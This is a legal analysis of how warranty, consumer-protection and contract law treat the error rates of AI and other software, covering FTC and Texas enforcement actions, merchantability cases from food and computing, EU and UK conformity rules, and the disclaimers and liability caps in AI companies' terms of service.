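A buyer who proves a breach must still show that it caused the loss. Suppose the seller promised an error rate of 1% and the true rate is 3%. Two of every three errors are then above the promised rate, but no one can tell which two. A buyer with hundreds of small losses could reasonably claim two-thirds of the total. A buyer with one large loss would have to argue that the error behind it was more likely than not an excess one. That argument works at 3% but fails at 1.5%, where only a third of the errors are excess. Some American courts reason the same way when a chemical raises the rate of a disease that also occurs without it, and ask whether the chemical at least doubled the risk. If the program kept to its 1% rate, the buyer has no claim under this warranty, even if a single error caused a large loss.

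### Enforcement against accuracy claims

Public authorities can act on a misleading figure without showing that anyone lost money. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and that at least four major Texas hospitals used its product. In September 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company. He called its metrics "likely inaccurate", according to Healthcare Dive.

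Pieces had by then generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate was per summary, it allowed for up to 54 critical errors. A reviewer who finds no critical errors in *n* summaries can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so supporting a rate of 0.001% would require reviewing some 300,000 summaries without finding one. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours.

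Pieces paid nothing under the settlement, but agreed either to explain to customers how it defines and calculates any such metric or to have an independent auditor check it. The company told The HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately. It also said that the agreement lasts five years, but that the attorney general can rescind it on request after one. Neither side had to prove its figure in court, so the actual rate remains unknown.

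Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, at $49 a month for unlimited use, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from the students' own tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company did not test the tool on such text.

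The students had tested the model on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic, and their results were public. Its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC compared this to a coin toss. The comparison is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether AI-written copy will pass as human, but less fair as a description of the whole tool, because a coin would also mislabel half of the human texts as AI-written. If both figures come from the same evenly split test, the tool mislabelled only about 4% of them.

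The FTC alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for it when making it. This was easier to prove than a breach of warranty, because a seller who lacks evidence can break the law even if the figure turns out to be right. The final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable" evidence. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, and email its customers about the settlement. The order generally runs for 20 years and requires no payment. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that it was still unsettled what counts as sufficient evidence for AI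 performance, though it will probably include information about training and testing.

Most newer federal cases concern either promised earnings or products that could not do what the seller claimed. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an advertising service called "Active Listening". The firms had said that the service picked up conversations through people's devices, but the agency alleged that they were reselling email lists. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes an $18 million judgment against Air AI, which sold business opportunities built on conversational AI. Workado is the only case in DiResta's survey that was about an accuracy percentage. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* concludes that the agency has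 largely stopped acting against AI companies over what their products can do. The "Active Listening" orders suggest that this is too strong for invented capabilities, but it may be right about error rates.

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement aimed mainly at companies that steer their systems' answers towards undisclosed goals, and it took comments until the end of the month, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) reports. Under the proposal, DiResta writes, wrong outputs are not necessarily deceptive by themselves, but misstating how likely they are can be. The agency would therefore compare a system's error rate with what the company told its customers.

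### Error rates in business contracts

A business with bargaining power can settle most of these questions in advance. A careful contract specifies the test documents or how to select them, what counts as an error, who marks the results and what score is needed to pass. The buyer runs an acceptance test before paying in full. This is the best time to discover a shortfall, because the burden of proof has not yet passed to the buyer. The EU's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI include an annex for specifying accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

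After acceptance, the provider must meet a service level, a standard that applies every month, and typically owes a credit against the next bill if it falls short. Chance variation makes this standard hard to set for an error rate. Suppose the contract promises 99% accuracy, the parties check 1,000 random outputs a month, and the provider owes a credit whenever they find more than 10 errors. A program that is exactly 99% accurate will trigger the credit by chance in about five months a year. If the parties instead set the trigger at 18 or more errors, that program will trigger the credit only about once in six years, but a program with a true error rate of 1.5% will avoid it in about three months out of four. Sensible providers therefore promise a somewhat worse rate than they measure, and sensible buyers ask for larger samples.

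The standard terms of the big cloud companies mostly don't address accuracy. Amazon's service-level agreement for Bedrock, its service for running language models, gives customers credits when too many requests fail with a server error, but a request that returns a false answer counts as successful. Customers who want a promise about accuracy have to negotiate one, and few small firms can.

### Insurance for model error

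Ordinary business insurance is poorly suited to accuracy guarantees. General liability policies cover injury, property damage and some harms such as defamation, but usually not a customer's purely financial loss. Professional liability policies for technology firms cover such losses but commonly exclude guarantees that go beyond what the law would impose anyway. A provider that promises 99% accuracy and delivers 97% may therefore be uninsured for the liability that its promise added.

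Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from general policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, issued optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The broadest, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar harms that arise out of generative AI, which it defines as a system that learns from data and can create content or responses. A chatbot clearly meets that definition. A program that labels an X-ray "normal" or "abnormal" probably does not, though an insurer could argue that a label is a response.

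Other insurers sell cover for the error rate itself. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered aiSure since 2018. A software provider guarantees its customers a level of performance, Munich Re examines the model and its test data, and the insurance covers what the provider owes if the model falls short. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a similar policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla gives the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

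A provider can insure against the risk that its error rate turns out higher than the tests suggested, for instance because the customers' documents differ from the test set. Such a policy would not cover the 5% of wrong answers that everybody expected at the outset. An insurer that covered those would charge their full cost plus a margin, so the provider does better to include that cost in its own price. The contract determines who bears the cost of the expected errors, and if it only promises a rate, the customer does.

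## Can software that sometimes errs be merchantable?

Most software contracts do not promise a particular error rate. The buyer may still have the implied warranty of merchantability if the software counts as a good and the seller has not excluded the warranty. This warranty guarantees only a minimum level of quality. Merchants developed much of that standard for goods like wheat and timber, which always include some bad kernels or boards.

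### Tolerances in the statute

The Maine Legislature's *§2-314. Implied warranty*, one state's version of the UCC rule, lists conditions that goods must all satisfy. They must "pass without objection in the trade under the contract description". If grain merchants accept wheat of a certain grade with a few damaged kernels in every hundred, the buyer must accept it too. Fungible goods, such as grain, in which one unit is as good as another, must be of "fair average quality". The UCC's official comment places this in the middle range of quality and adds that "a fair percentage of the least is permissible". Goods must also be of even kind and quality, within the variations the agreement permits, and fit for their ordinary purposes.

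The tests of fair average quality and evenness compare one unit with another, so they add little for software, where every copy of a program is identical. A program's wrong outputs resemble the bad kernels in a load of wheat, but the customer buys the program, not a batch of outputs. A firm that sells 10,000 pages of machine-made transcripts is more like a grain merchant. For most software, the warranty therefore depends on what the trade accepts and what counts as an ordinary purpose.

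Under the D.C. Council's text of § 2-315, a seller also promises that the goods will be fit for the buyer's particular purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on its skill to choose suitable goods. The official comment, which the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* reprints, uses shoes to distinguish a particular purpose from the ordinary one. People generally buy shoes to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer wants a pair for climbing mountains.

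A program that mishears one word in 50 may be good enough for taking meeting notes. But if a hospital tells the vendor that it wants to record drug doses and asks the vendor to pick a suitable product, the vendor probably breaches the warranty by supplying that program. The buyer has to let the vendor know enough about the use to see that the ordinary error rate is too high, but does not have to name a percentage.

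### Bones and shells

American courts have dealt with expected flaws more often in food than in software. In *Mix v. Ingersoll Candy* (1936), a customer swallowed a fragment of bone in a chicken pie. The California Supreme Court rejected his claim because bones are natural to chicken and eaters should be ready for them, whereas glass or wire would be foreign to the pie. This rule, called the foreign-natural test, does not consider how often bones turn up.

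Many courts have since moved to a reasonable-expectation test. In *Jackson v. Nestlé-Beich* (1992), a woman broke a tooth on a piece of pecan shell in a chocolate-covered pecan caramel. The Illinois Supreme Court let her case go ahead because a jury could find that people who buy such sweets do not expect shells, even though shells are natural to pecans. The two tests often give the same result. In *Webster v. Blue Ship Tea Room* (1964), Massachusetts' highest court held that a diner who choked on a fish bone in New England chowder should have anticipated it, citing traditional recipes that call for large pieces of fish.

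*Coffer v. Standard Brands* (1976) comes closest to ruling on an acceptable error rate. A customer in North Carolina hurt a tooth on an unshelled filbert in a jar of shelled nuts. State rules based on federal grading standards allowed a small share of unshelled nuts, and the appeals court held that the jar was merchantable, so the customer bore the loss.

A dish's name does not necessarily rule out the flaw either. In *Berkheimer v. REKM* (2024), the Ohio Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against a man who tore his oesophagus on a bone in a "boneless wing". The majority treated "boneless" as a cooking style and thought diners could reasonably expect a bone and guard against it.

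A chatbot's provider would almost always win under the foreign-natural test, because fabricated statements come from the same process as true ones and are as natural to generated text as bones are to fish. The reasonable-expectation test gives a more sensible answer, since it depends on both what buyers know and what they can do about it. Somebody eating chowder can chew carefully, but a doctor who receives a fluent two-page summary of a patient's file with one invented allergy in it can find the error only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

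### Bugs in the English courts

In *Eurodynamic Systems v General Automation* (1988), the main English case on ordinary bugs, the judge, Johan Steyn, refused to treat software as unmerchantable merely because it had bugs. Bradgate (1999), in *Beyond the Millennium*, reports two reasons for the decision: a buyer of new software must know that it may contain bugs that will be fixed over time, and the supplier had undertaken to support the system on site and fix any that appeared.

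The Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in *Saphena v Allied Collection Agencies*, where a debt-collection firm had commissioned a system and ended the relationship before the programmers finished correcting it. The case note *Saphena Computing Ltd v Allied Collection Agencies Ltd* records expert evidence that bugs are inevitable in a system written for one customer. Lord Justice Staughton reasoned that such software may need testing and modification after delivery, so delivering it with a defect is not in itself a breach. The supplier is entitled to a reasonable time to fix it.

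Both judges tolerated bugs because someone was going to fix them. Irreducible errors can't be fixed, so a provider of AI software can rely only on the judges' reasoning about what buyers know.

*St Albans v ICL* (1996) shows that the inevitability of bugs is little defence when a contract calls for one right answer. According to the judgment in legalguide.ie's *Systems Supply*, the program put the relevant population at 97,384.7 instead of 94,418.7, an overstatement of about 3%, and the council set its tax too low as a result. ICL argued that a council which buys a system still under development agrees to take it "bugs and all". The Court of Appeal held that the supplier must still provide software that can do what the customer expects of it at that stage. ICL had agreed to supply a system that would count the names accurately, and it had to pay £685,000 plus interest for the error.

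The result depended on the task. A database count has one right answer, and a correct program gets it every time. If the council had bought a program to forecast next year's population, a 3% error would have been weak evidence of a defect.

A seller can also raise the standard by the way it describes the product. In *Sam Business Systems Ltd v Hedley and Company* (2002), a software firm had sold stockbrokers a package that it said already worked well elsewhere. The England and Wales High Court concluded that a system sold as "tried and tested" should have no bugs and that any bugs are defects, though a supplier who fixes them quickly and free of charge may owe nothing. This standard is probably too strict for complex software, and the supplier escaped most of the consequences because the court upheld its exclusion clause.

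Other suppliers write a tolerance for errors into the contract. The terms in a dispute between Southwark, a London council, and IBM stated that the software's maker did not guarantee freedom from "minor errors not materially affecting such performance", as Pinsent Masons reports. The word "minor" needs care. In *Anglo Group v Winther Browne* (2000), the judge treated one fault as minor partly because it did not crash the whole system. By that test, a chatbot could repeatedly give false answers without having a serious fault, because the answers would not crash the system.

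### Disks and dashboards

Hardware failures fall on particular units. Amstrad, a British computer maker, claimed that 56,660 Seagate hard disks it bought in 1988 caused most of its flagship PCs to malfunction, according to Computerworld New Zealand. The High Court awarded it £57.5 million in 1997, and *Amstrad wins pounds 57m damages against US supplier* (Harrison, 1997) put the total at up to nearly £100 million with interest. Seagate later settled for about £75 million. No tolerance the trade could claim would cover a failure that disables most of a product line, so the award gives little guidance on a failure rate of, say, 5%. *History (1999): California Court Rejected Suit Filed by Amstrad 1991* (Maleval, 2022) reports that Amstrad's similar suit against another disk maker, Western Digital, failed in California.

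A later American dispute concerned published failure rates. Buyers sued Seagate in 2016 after Backblaze, a backup storage company, reported that about 43% of its three-terabyte Seagate desktop drives had failed in 2014. Seagate's specification gave an annual failure rate below 1%. But Backblaze packed the drives into racks and ran them around the clock, while Seagate had designed them for desktop computers, so Backblaze's figure did not measure how often they failed in ordinary use. In 2018 the court refused to certify a class, so each buyer had to pursue a separate claim over a single drive.

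If a disk model has a 1% failure rate, one buyer in 100 gets a disk that fails. American courts mostly reject warranty claims from buyers whose own unit works, however many others have failed, so they can judge each disk separately and rarely have to decide what failure rate is tolerable. But all buyers of a program with a 1% error rate have the same program, so either that rate is acceptable or every copy is unmerchantable. Amstrad was in much the same position as a software buyer because it bought disks by the thousand.

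The class action over MyFord Touch, a touchscreen system for navigation, phone calls and climate control, concerned an alleged fault shared by every unit. The *Settlement Agreement* (2019) records 24 named plaintiffs from 15 states. They alleged that a flaw in the base software made the system freeze, lose its navigation and stall the image from the reversing camera. Ford asked for judgment without a trial, arguing that the cars still drove. It cited 2012 surveys in which most customers were "mostly satisfied" with most features, and an expert analysis in which cars with the system had lower crash and injury rates than cars without it.

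Judge Edward Chen refused to rule for the defendant on this question in his 2018 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion*. In California, a merchantable car must be safe, reliable and substantially free of defects, so an unreliable car can be unmerchantable even if it isn't dangerous. He distinguished cases in which a part worked until it broke and a mechanic could replace it. A defect can make a car unmerchantable if its symptoms persist and no replacement part cures it, even if the car still gets its owner to work. He left the jury to weigh the surveys and crash rates against the drivers' evidence.

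This reasoning is less favorable to AI providers than the English cases, because irreducible errors persist by definition. But Chen decided only that a jury could find for the drivers, and the case settled before one did. The drivers also said the system froze mid-journey and often forced them to pull over and restart it, so he did not have to decide how rare a fault must be to be tolerable.

The experts in the case also tried to estimate how much the defect reduced the system's value. One assumed that a defective system was worth nothing to buyers. Another surveyed consumers, who valued the system at $1,850, but at $729 less when asked to imagine a salesperson telling them that it had a glitch and that a free fix would follow when ready. A similar survey could estimate what buyers would pay for an invoice reader with a 3% error rate and for one with a 1% rate, and the difference would be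 a fair measure of damages.

### One chip, two error rates

This assumes that the parties can agree on the error rate. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. The chip used a table of about a thousand entries for division, and Intel had left out five of them. For most numbers this made no difference, but 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 came out as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

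Intel and IBM did not dispute what was wrong with the Pentium chip, but they disagreed about how often an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet the error. Intel announced that it would happen once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with Pentium chips but also backed a rival processor, calculated once in 24 days.

Intel assumed 1,000 divisions a day and a one in 9 billion chance of an error in each, which is right for random numbers. That works out to one error every 9 million days, or roughly 25,000 years, close to the figure Intel announced. IBM assumed that a spreadsheet performs about 5,000 divisions a second while recalculating, and that people recalculate for about 15 minutes a day, which makes over 4 million divisions a day. It also argued that the numbers people use in spreadsheets are not random and can raise the chance of an error to one in 100 million. At that rate, an error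 would occur every three to four weeks.

The two results differ by a factor of about 400,000. A factor of roughly 90 comes from the kind of numbers assumed, and a factor of more than 4,000 from the amount of use. Fifteen minutes of continuous recalculation a day seems too much for a typical office, while 1,000 divisions a day seems too few, since one modest worksheet needs that many each time it updates. At 100,000 divisions a day, an error would occur about every 250 years on Intel's odds and about every three years on IBM's. An error every three years would probably be acceptable to someone calculating sales commissions, but might not be to an engineer checking bridges.

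A court applying § 2-314 would have had to decide which user was the ordinary one, but no court reached that question. Intel at first offered new chips only to customers who could show that they needed them. In December 1994 it agreed to replace the chip for anyone who asked, and it took a $475 million charge.

Even at the error rate Intel estimated, the flaw was hard to excuse, because Intel had known about it for months and had a corrected design. Bradgate points out that buyers who tolerate unknown bugs do not expect a supplier to keep selling a product with a bug it has discovered. An avoidable error that occurs once in 250 years may therefore be a worse breach than an unavoidable one that occurs every week.

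### Conformity in the EU and the UK

European consumer law uses a conformity standard rather than merchantability. The standard protects only consumers, so a bank or hospital must rely on its contract and national sales law. *Article 8 Objective requirements for conformity*, from Directive (EU) 2019/770, applies to digital content and digital services, including cloud software. The product must be fit for the normal uses of products of its type. It must also have the qualities and performance that are normal for that type and that the consumer may reasonably expect, taking account of advertising and other public statements.

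The word "normal" makes the error rate of comparable products relevant to the test, much as "pass without objection in the trade" does. But the product must also meet consumers' reasonable expectations, so a chatbot can fail the test because of a fault that every chatbot has.

If the contract provides for continuous supply, as a subscription does, the product must conform for the whole period. If the consumer complains of a fault during that period, the trader must prove that the product conformed. This reverses the American rule on accepted goods and would spare the consumer most of the sampling needed to prove an error rate. The trader can depart from the standard only if it specifically tells the consumer that a particular characteristic falls short and the consumer accepts this "expressly and separately". A line under the chat window about possible mistakes is unlikely to meet that condition.

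The UK's *Consumer Rights Act 2015* requires digital content to be of a quality that a reasonable person would consider satisfactory, taking into account its description, its price and public statements about it. The government's official notes to the Act say that some bugs are the norm in a complex game or program on release, so a reasonable person might not expect it to be free from minor defects. A music track that stops before the end, however, would not be satisfactory. Buyers would also expect less of a 69p app than of one that costs £5.99. A British trader can avoid liability for a flaw more easily than a European one, by specifically drawing the buyer's attention to it before the contract.

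One provision of the Act could apply to a single wrong answer. When a consumer uses software on the trader's servers, the quality standard applies to the content that the servers transmit "on each occasion". Read literally, this requires every chatbot reply to be satisfactory, so a dangerous error in one reply would breach the Act even if the previous thousand were perfect. The drafters had online games and streamed music in mind, and a trader either delivers the correct version of a song or does not. A court could respond that a reasonable person judges a chatbot's reply knowing that some will be wrong, but that argument is much more convincing for a question about medieval trade than for arithmetic.

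UK and EU law also differ on free products. *The Consumer Rights Act*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, explains that the UK rights depend on the consumer paying a price. The EU directive also covers many consumers who provide personal data instead, so someone who uses a free chatbot may have a conformity claim in Dublin but not in Belfast.

### Compared with what?

"Normal", "ordinary" and "satisfactory" all need a standard of comparison. The most obvious is rival products, but for AI that sets a loose limit. On the hard factual test described earlier, one leading model gave more than four times as many wrong answers as another. Customers buy both without objection, so a court that looked only at what the trade accepts would have to tolerate at least that difference. The separate requirement of fitness for ordinary purposes matters most when every product on the market errs too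 often for the job, because comparing them will not reveal the problem.

A comparison with people is more natural when the software replaces them. Suppose a clerk misreads 3% of invoices, a program 2% and the best rival program 0.5%. The program makes fewer errors than the clerk, so it seems fit for its purpose, but it may be below the standard of the trade. A court that compares only overall error rates will miss differences that matter to the buyer. A tired clerk may misread a 7 as a 1, which a colleague knows to look for, while a program may invent an entire invoice line that looks as neat as the rest. Human professionals are also an odd standard for a warranty, because they usually promise reasonable care and not a result.

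A third comparison is with other versions of the same product, and this standard changes quickly. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison of two small models, the older model made almost three times as many errors as the newer one. A seller who still offered the older model at the newer one's price and under a similar description would have trouble arguing that its error rate was normal. Under the EU directive, a trader must supply the most recent version available when the consumer signs up, unless the parties agree otherwise.

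Newer versions can be worse for some buyers. The Anthropic model that abstained less often than its predecessor gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A student may prefer the newer model, but a paralegal who checks citations may prefer the older one because it abstains more often. Both are ordinary users, and no single error rate would describe what both can reasonably expect.

Buyers' expectations can also fall. As more people read about fabricated answers, it becomes harder for a buyer to claim that one was a surprise, just as the diner in Massachusetts could not claim to be surprised by a bone. Providers would then benefit from their products' bad reputation. Courts can limit this by asking what buyers may fairly demand at the price. The Illinois court in effect did so with the pecan shell, since anyone who thinks about it knows that pecans have shells.

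Under the UCC, merchantability depends on the condition of the goods at delivery, so a hospital that installs a program in 2026 cannot complain in 2028 that newer ones make half as many errors. The position is less clear for a consumer with a two-year subscription in the EU, because the service must conform throughout. The better reading is probably that expectations are fixed when the consumer subscribes. The directive requires only the updates that keep a product in conformity, and an update that halves the error rate is an improvement the consumer never paid for. If "normal" quality instead meant normal on the day of the complaint, a provider that left its model unchanged could later be in breach. Under the better reading, a provider that replaces the model during the two years must keep at least the quality the consumer could expect at the start.

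## What do the disclaimers in AI terms of service achieve?

The implied warranty of merchantability protects buyers only if the seller has not excluded it, and the large AI companies all exclude it in their American terms. They also warn that outputs may be wrong, tell most users to check them, and limit the damages anyone can recover. Some of these clauses work very well and others hardly at all, depending on the kind of loss, who suffers it, and in which country.

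### What the companies write

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which covers individuals outside Europe, attributes inaccurate outputs to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". Users agree to evaluate outputs before using them, and not to use an output about a person for decisions on matters such as that person's credit, job or medical care. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) gives the most informative warning, that a detailed or specific output can look right and still contain serious mistakes. Google (2026) disclaims any warranty of accuracy and asks users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice, but its general terms impose no wider duty to check outputs.

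Microsoft (2025) told users that its Copilot assistant was "for entertainment purposes only". Windows Central reported that a spokesperson later said the phrase dated from Copilot's beginnings as a search companion. Such a label adds little protection, since a court would ask what people ordinarily use the product for. Copilot also falls under Microsoft's general services agreement. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the agreement's "as is" clause, and another ConductAtlas entry gives $10 as the most that a user of a free service can recover.

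Businesses get different contracts. The table includes the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which took effect in June 2025 according to ConductAtlas. Where a cap has two figures, the greater one applies.

| Terms | Date | "As is" | Accuracy warning | Duty to check outputs | Liability cap | Who indemnifies the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
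| OpenAI, individuals | January 2026 | Yes | May not always be accurate | Yes | 12 months' fees or $100 | Business users |
| Anthropic, individuals | October 2025 | Yes | May look accurate and be materially wrong | Yes, independently | 6 months' fees or $100 | All users |
| Google, all users (US) | July 2026 | Yes | No warranty of accuracy | Only a warning about professional advice | 12 months' fees or $200 | Business users |
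| Microsoft, Copilot | October 2025 | Yes, in the general agreement | May seem convincing and be wrong | Yes | $10 for free services | All users |
| OpenAI, businesses | May 2025 | Yes, apart from one warranty | No warranty of accuracy | Yes | 12 months' fees | Each side, for different claims |
| Anthropic, businesses | June 2025 | Yes | Factual statements may be false | Yes, and customers must warn their own users | 12 months' fees | Each side, for different claims |

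OpenAI warrants to business customers only that its services will match the documentation in all material respects. Its terms exclude any guarantee that the content will be accurate. A customer could therefore complain that a documented feature does not work, but probably not that an answer was false.

Errors can cost more when the software acts on its own answers. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, users are responsible for what its agents do and buy, and must promptly raise mistakes with their bank or payment provider. But JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). US payment rules partly support the bank, because they generally do not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account. Instacart, a grocery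 delivery company, disclaims responsibility for tools that "may introduce errors and act inconsistently with your intent", as quoted by ConductAtlas. If an agent orders 40 kilos of onions instead of four, the AI company, the shop and the bank may all hold the shopper responsible.

### Why these clauses usually work in the United States

AI companies use both of the methods that UCC § 2-316 gives sellers for excluding the implied warranties. One is a conspicuous disclaimer, which has to mention merchantability by name to exclude that warranty. The other is a phrase such as "as is" or "with all faults", which ordinary buyers understand to mean that there is no implied warranty.

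A disclaimer is conspicuous if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it. Anthropic and Google both tell users that they write the clause in capitals for this reason, but capitals don't guarantee that a court will find it conspicuous. In *In re Bassett* (2002), a case about a bankruptcy form, the Ninth Circuit mocked lawyers who think the caps lock key makes any text conspicuous. The 2022 amendments to the UCC direct courts to look at all the circumstances.

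These rules govern goods. If a court treats a cloud chatbot as a service, the warranty of merchantability probably never arose. The disclaimer therefore mainly protects the provider if a court treats the software as a good instead.

Under § 2-316, a buyer who examines the goods before the contract, or refuses to, also loses the implied warranties for any defect that an examination ought to have revealed. A free trial is more likely to reveal a high error rate than a low one. A buyer who tries 50 typical documents on a program with a 10% error rate has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one error. At an error rate of 0.5%, the buyer has a 78% chance of seeing no errors, so a court should not expect a short trial to have revealed the problem.

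Even if a warranty survives, § 2-719 lets the parties limit the remedy, for example to a refund. They can also exclude consequential damages, such as lost profits, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which roughly means grossly unfair. Courts presume that excluding consequential damages for personal injuries from consumer goods is unconscionable, but they don't presume this for commercial losses.

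In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1980), a company had bought a computer system that never did most of what the seller promised. The seller had limited the remedy to repairs, which did not fix the system. The Third Circuit applied § 2-719, which restores a buyer's ordinary remedies when a limited remedy "fails of its essential purpose". But it upheld a separate clause excluding consequential losses, because both sides were businesses. The buyer eventually won about $202,000 in direct damages for a system that had cost about $46,000, because the award was based on what the promised system would have been worth. The AI companies' caps on damages, mostly set at a year's fees, would block an award like that too.

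Courts have enforced such limits even when the loss was large and the fault obvious. The construction company M.A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare its bid for a Seattle hospital project, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The program's licence limited damages to the licence fee. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), the Washington Supreme Court enforced the limit, reasoning that Mortenson had agreed to the licence by installing and using the program.

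Online providers need a clear sign that users agreed to their terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court in New York refused to bind people who had clicked a download button when the terms were visible only further down the page. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit required a notice that a reasonable person would see and an action that unambiguously shows agreement. An account holder who clicked "I agree" next to a visible link to the terms will rarely escape them. Microsoft also treats people who use Copilot without logging in as having agreed, which is much easier to challenge.

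Other clauses determine whether anybody sues. OpenAI's individual users must take disputes to arbitration individually unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. They can still use small claims courts, but they cannot join a class action. Few people will pursue an $80 loss alone. When an error costs many users a small amount each, these clauses probably save the company more money than the disclaimer does.

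### What defeats a disclaimer in the United States

A seller cannot make a specific promise and disclaim it in the same contract. Under § 2-316, courts read the promise and the disclaimer together where that is reasonable, and otherwise the promise prevails. If a seller promises "99% accurate on scanned invoices" but adds "we do not warrant accuracy", the buyer can enforce the figure. But the buyer first has to get the figure into evidence. Many contracts, including OpenAI's, state that they are the entire agreement, and a court may then refuse to hear what a salesperson promised beforehand, so a careful buyer will have the figure written into the contract.

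Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a 1975 federal statute, a supplier that gives a written warranty on a consumer product cannot disclaim the implied warranties, though it can limit how long they last if the written warranty is itself limited. A written warranty includes a promise that the product will "meet a specified level of performance over a specified period of time". A promise that translation earbuds will get 95% of words right for two years would probably qualify, while a bare claim of 95% accuracy would not. But the Act covers only tangible products, so it would not stop a company that sells the same translation program as an online subscription from disclaiming the implied warranties.

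Several states protect consumers further. Massachusetts and Maryland do not let sellers exclude the implied warranties in consumer sales. In California, a shop can sell consumer goods "as is" only if it attaches a conspicuous notice to the goods and gives no express warranty. These statutes also help buyers of devices more than subscribers.

California law governs the American terms of both OpenAI and Google, and it voids clauses that exempt a company from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also voids clauses that only cap the damages for wilful injury. A provider that knowingly lied about its error rate could therefore not rely on its $100 cap. The ruling still lets parties limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

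### Does "may be wrong" disclose a known error rate?

A provider may know much more about its software's errors than its terms reveal. Under § 3.05(b) of the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* (2010), a company that supplies software for money warrants that the software contains no material hidden defects of which the company was aware at the time. No contract term can exclude this warranty. A defect is hidden if it would not surface in the testing that the customer did or should have done. The supplier can avoid liability by disclosing the defect clearly enough that a reasonable customer would understand its existence and basic nature. The *Principles* cover paid access to software as well as copies of it.

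The Principles are recommendations, and courts have seldom relied on them. Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which usually disagree about software licences, jointly objected to them before the institute approved them in 2009. Suppliers worried that the terms "material" and "hidden" were vague enough to invite lawsuits over the many known bugs in any large program. The rule might well have changed the result in the Mortenson case, because Timberline knew about the bug and had already sent some customers a corrected version.

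An error rate that nobody can lower and that customers expect is probably not a defect. The harder case is a rate that the provider knows is much worse than customers would suppose. For example, a company's tests might show that its chatbot misstates the maximum dose for 1% of adult medicines and 12% of children's medicines. The warning "outputs may not always be accurate" discloses that errors exist, but a parent who reads it learns nothing about their basic nature, since the warning would also be true if both rates were 0.1%. The general warning should therefore fail the Principles' test.

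The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of vague warnings in a 2023 case brought by Facebook's shareholders. The company had warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm the business. The shareholders alleged that it already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. The court held that presenting a risk as hypothetical can mislead people if it has already materialised. Securities law is stricter about disclosure than contract law, but the warning that an AI's output "may be inaccurate" is open to the same criticism when the provider has measured how often the output is wrong.

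Customers could use the error rates to decide which outputs to check. If a firm uses the program that misreads 0.5% of typed invoices and 5.5% of handwritten ones to process 900 typed and 100 handwritten invoices, it should expect 4.5 errors among the typed invoices and 5.5 among the handwritten ones. Knowing both rates, the firm can catch more than half of the errors by checking only the 100 handwritten invoices. If it knows only that outputs may be wrong, it has to check all 1,000, which may take as long as entering them by hand, or accept the risk of errors.

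Providers can reasonably object to publishing an error rate, because it varies with the task and with how the tester counts errors, so a single figure could mislead more than a general warning. A provider with results from hundreds of tests also cannot show every user all of them. It could still name the uses in which it knows its product does far worse than users would expect, which is roughly all the Principles would require.

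A more serious weakness is that the rule applies only to defects the supplier actually knew about. A company that never tests its chatbot on children's medicines has nothing to disclose. The rule therefore gives companies a reason to avoid testing, unless another branch of law makes them liable for defects they should have found.

### Limits in the EU and the UK

European consumers have rights that a contract cannot remove. Under Directive 93/13/EEC, on unfair terms in consumer contracts, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that exclude liability for a death or injury caused by the trader and those that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the trader performs badly. A $100 cap on all claims would be suspect on both grounds.

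A provider's best reply is that courts do not review the fairness of plainly worded terms that define a contract's main subject matter. It could argue that it sells a fallible chatbot and that the accuracy warning describes the product. This argument might protect the warning from review, but not the liability cap, which does not describe the chatbot.

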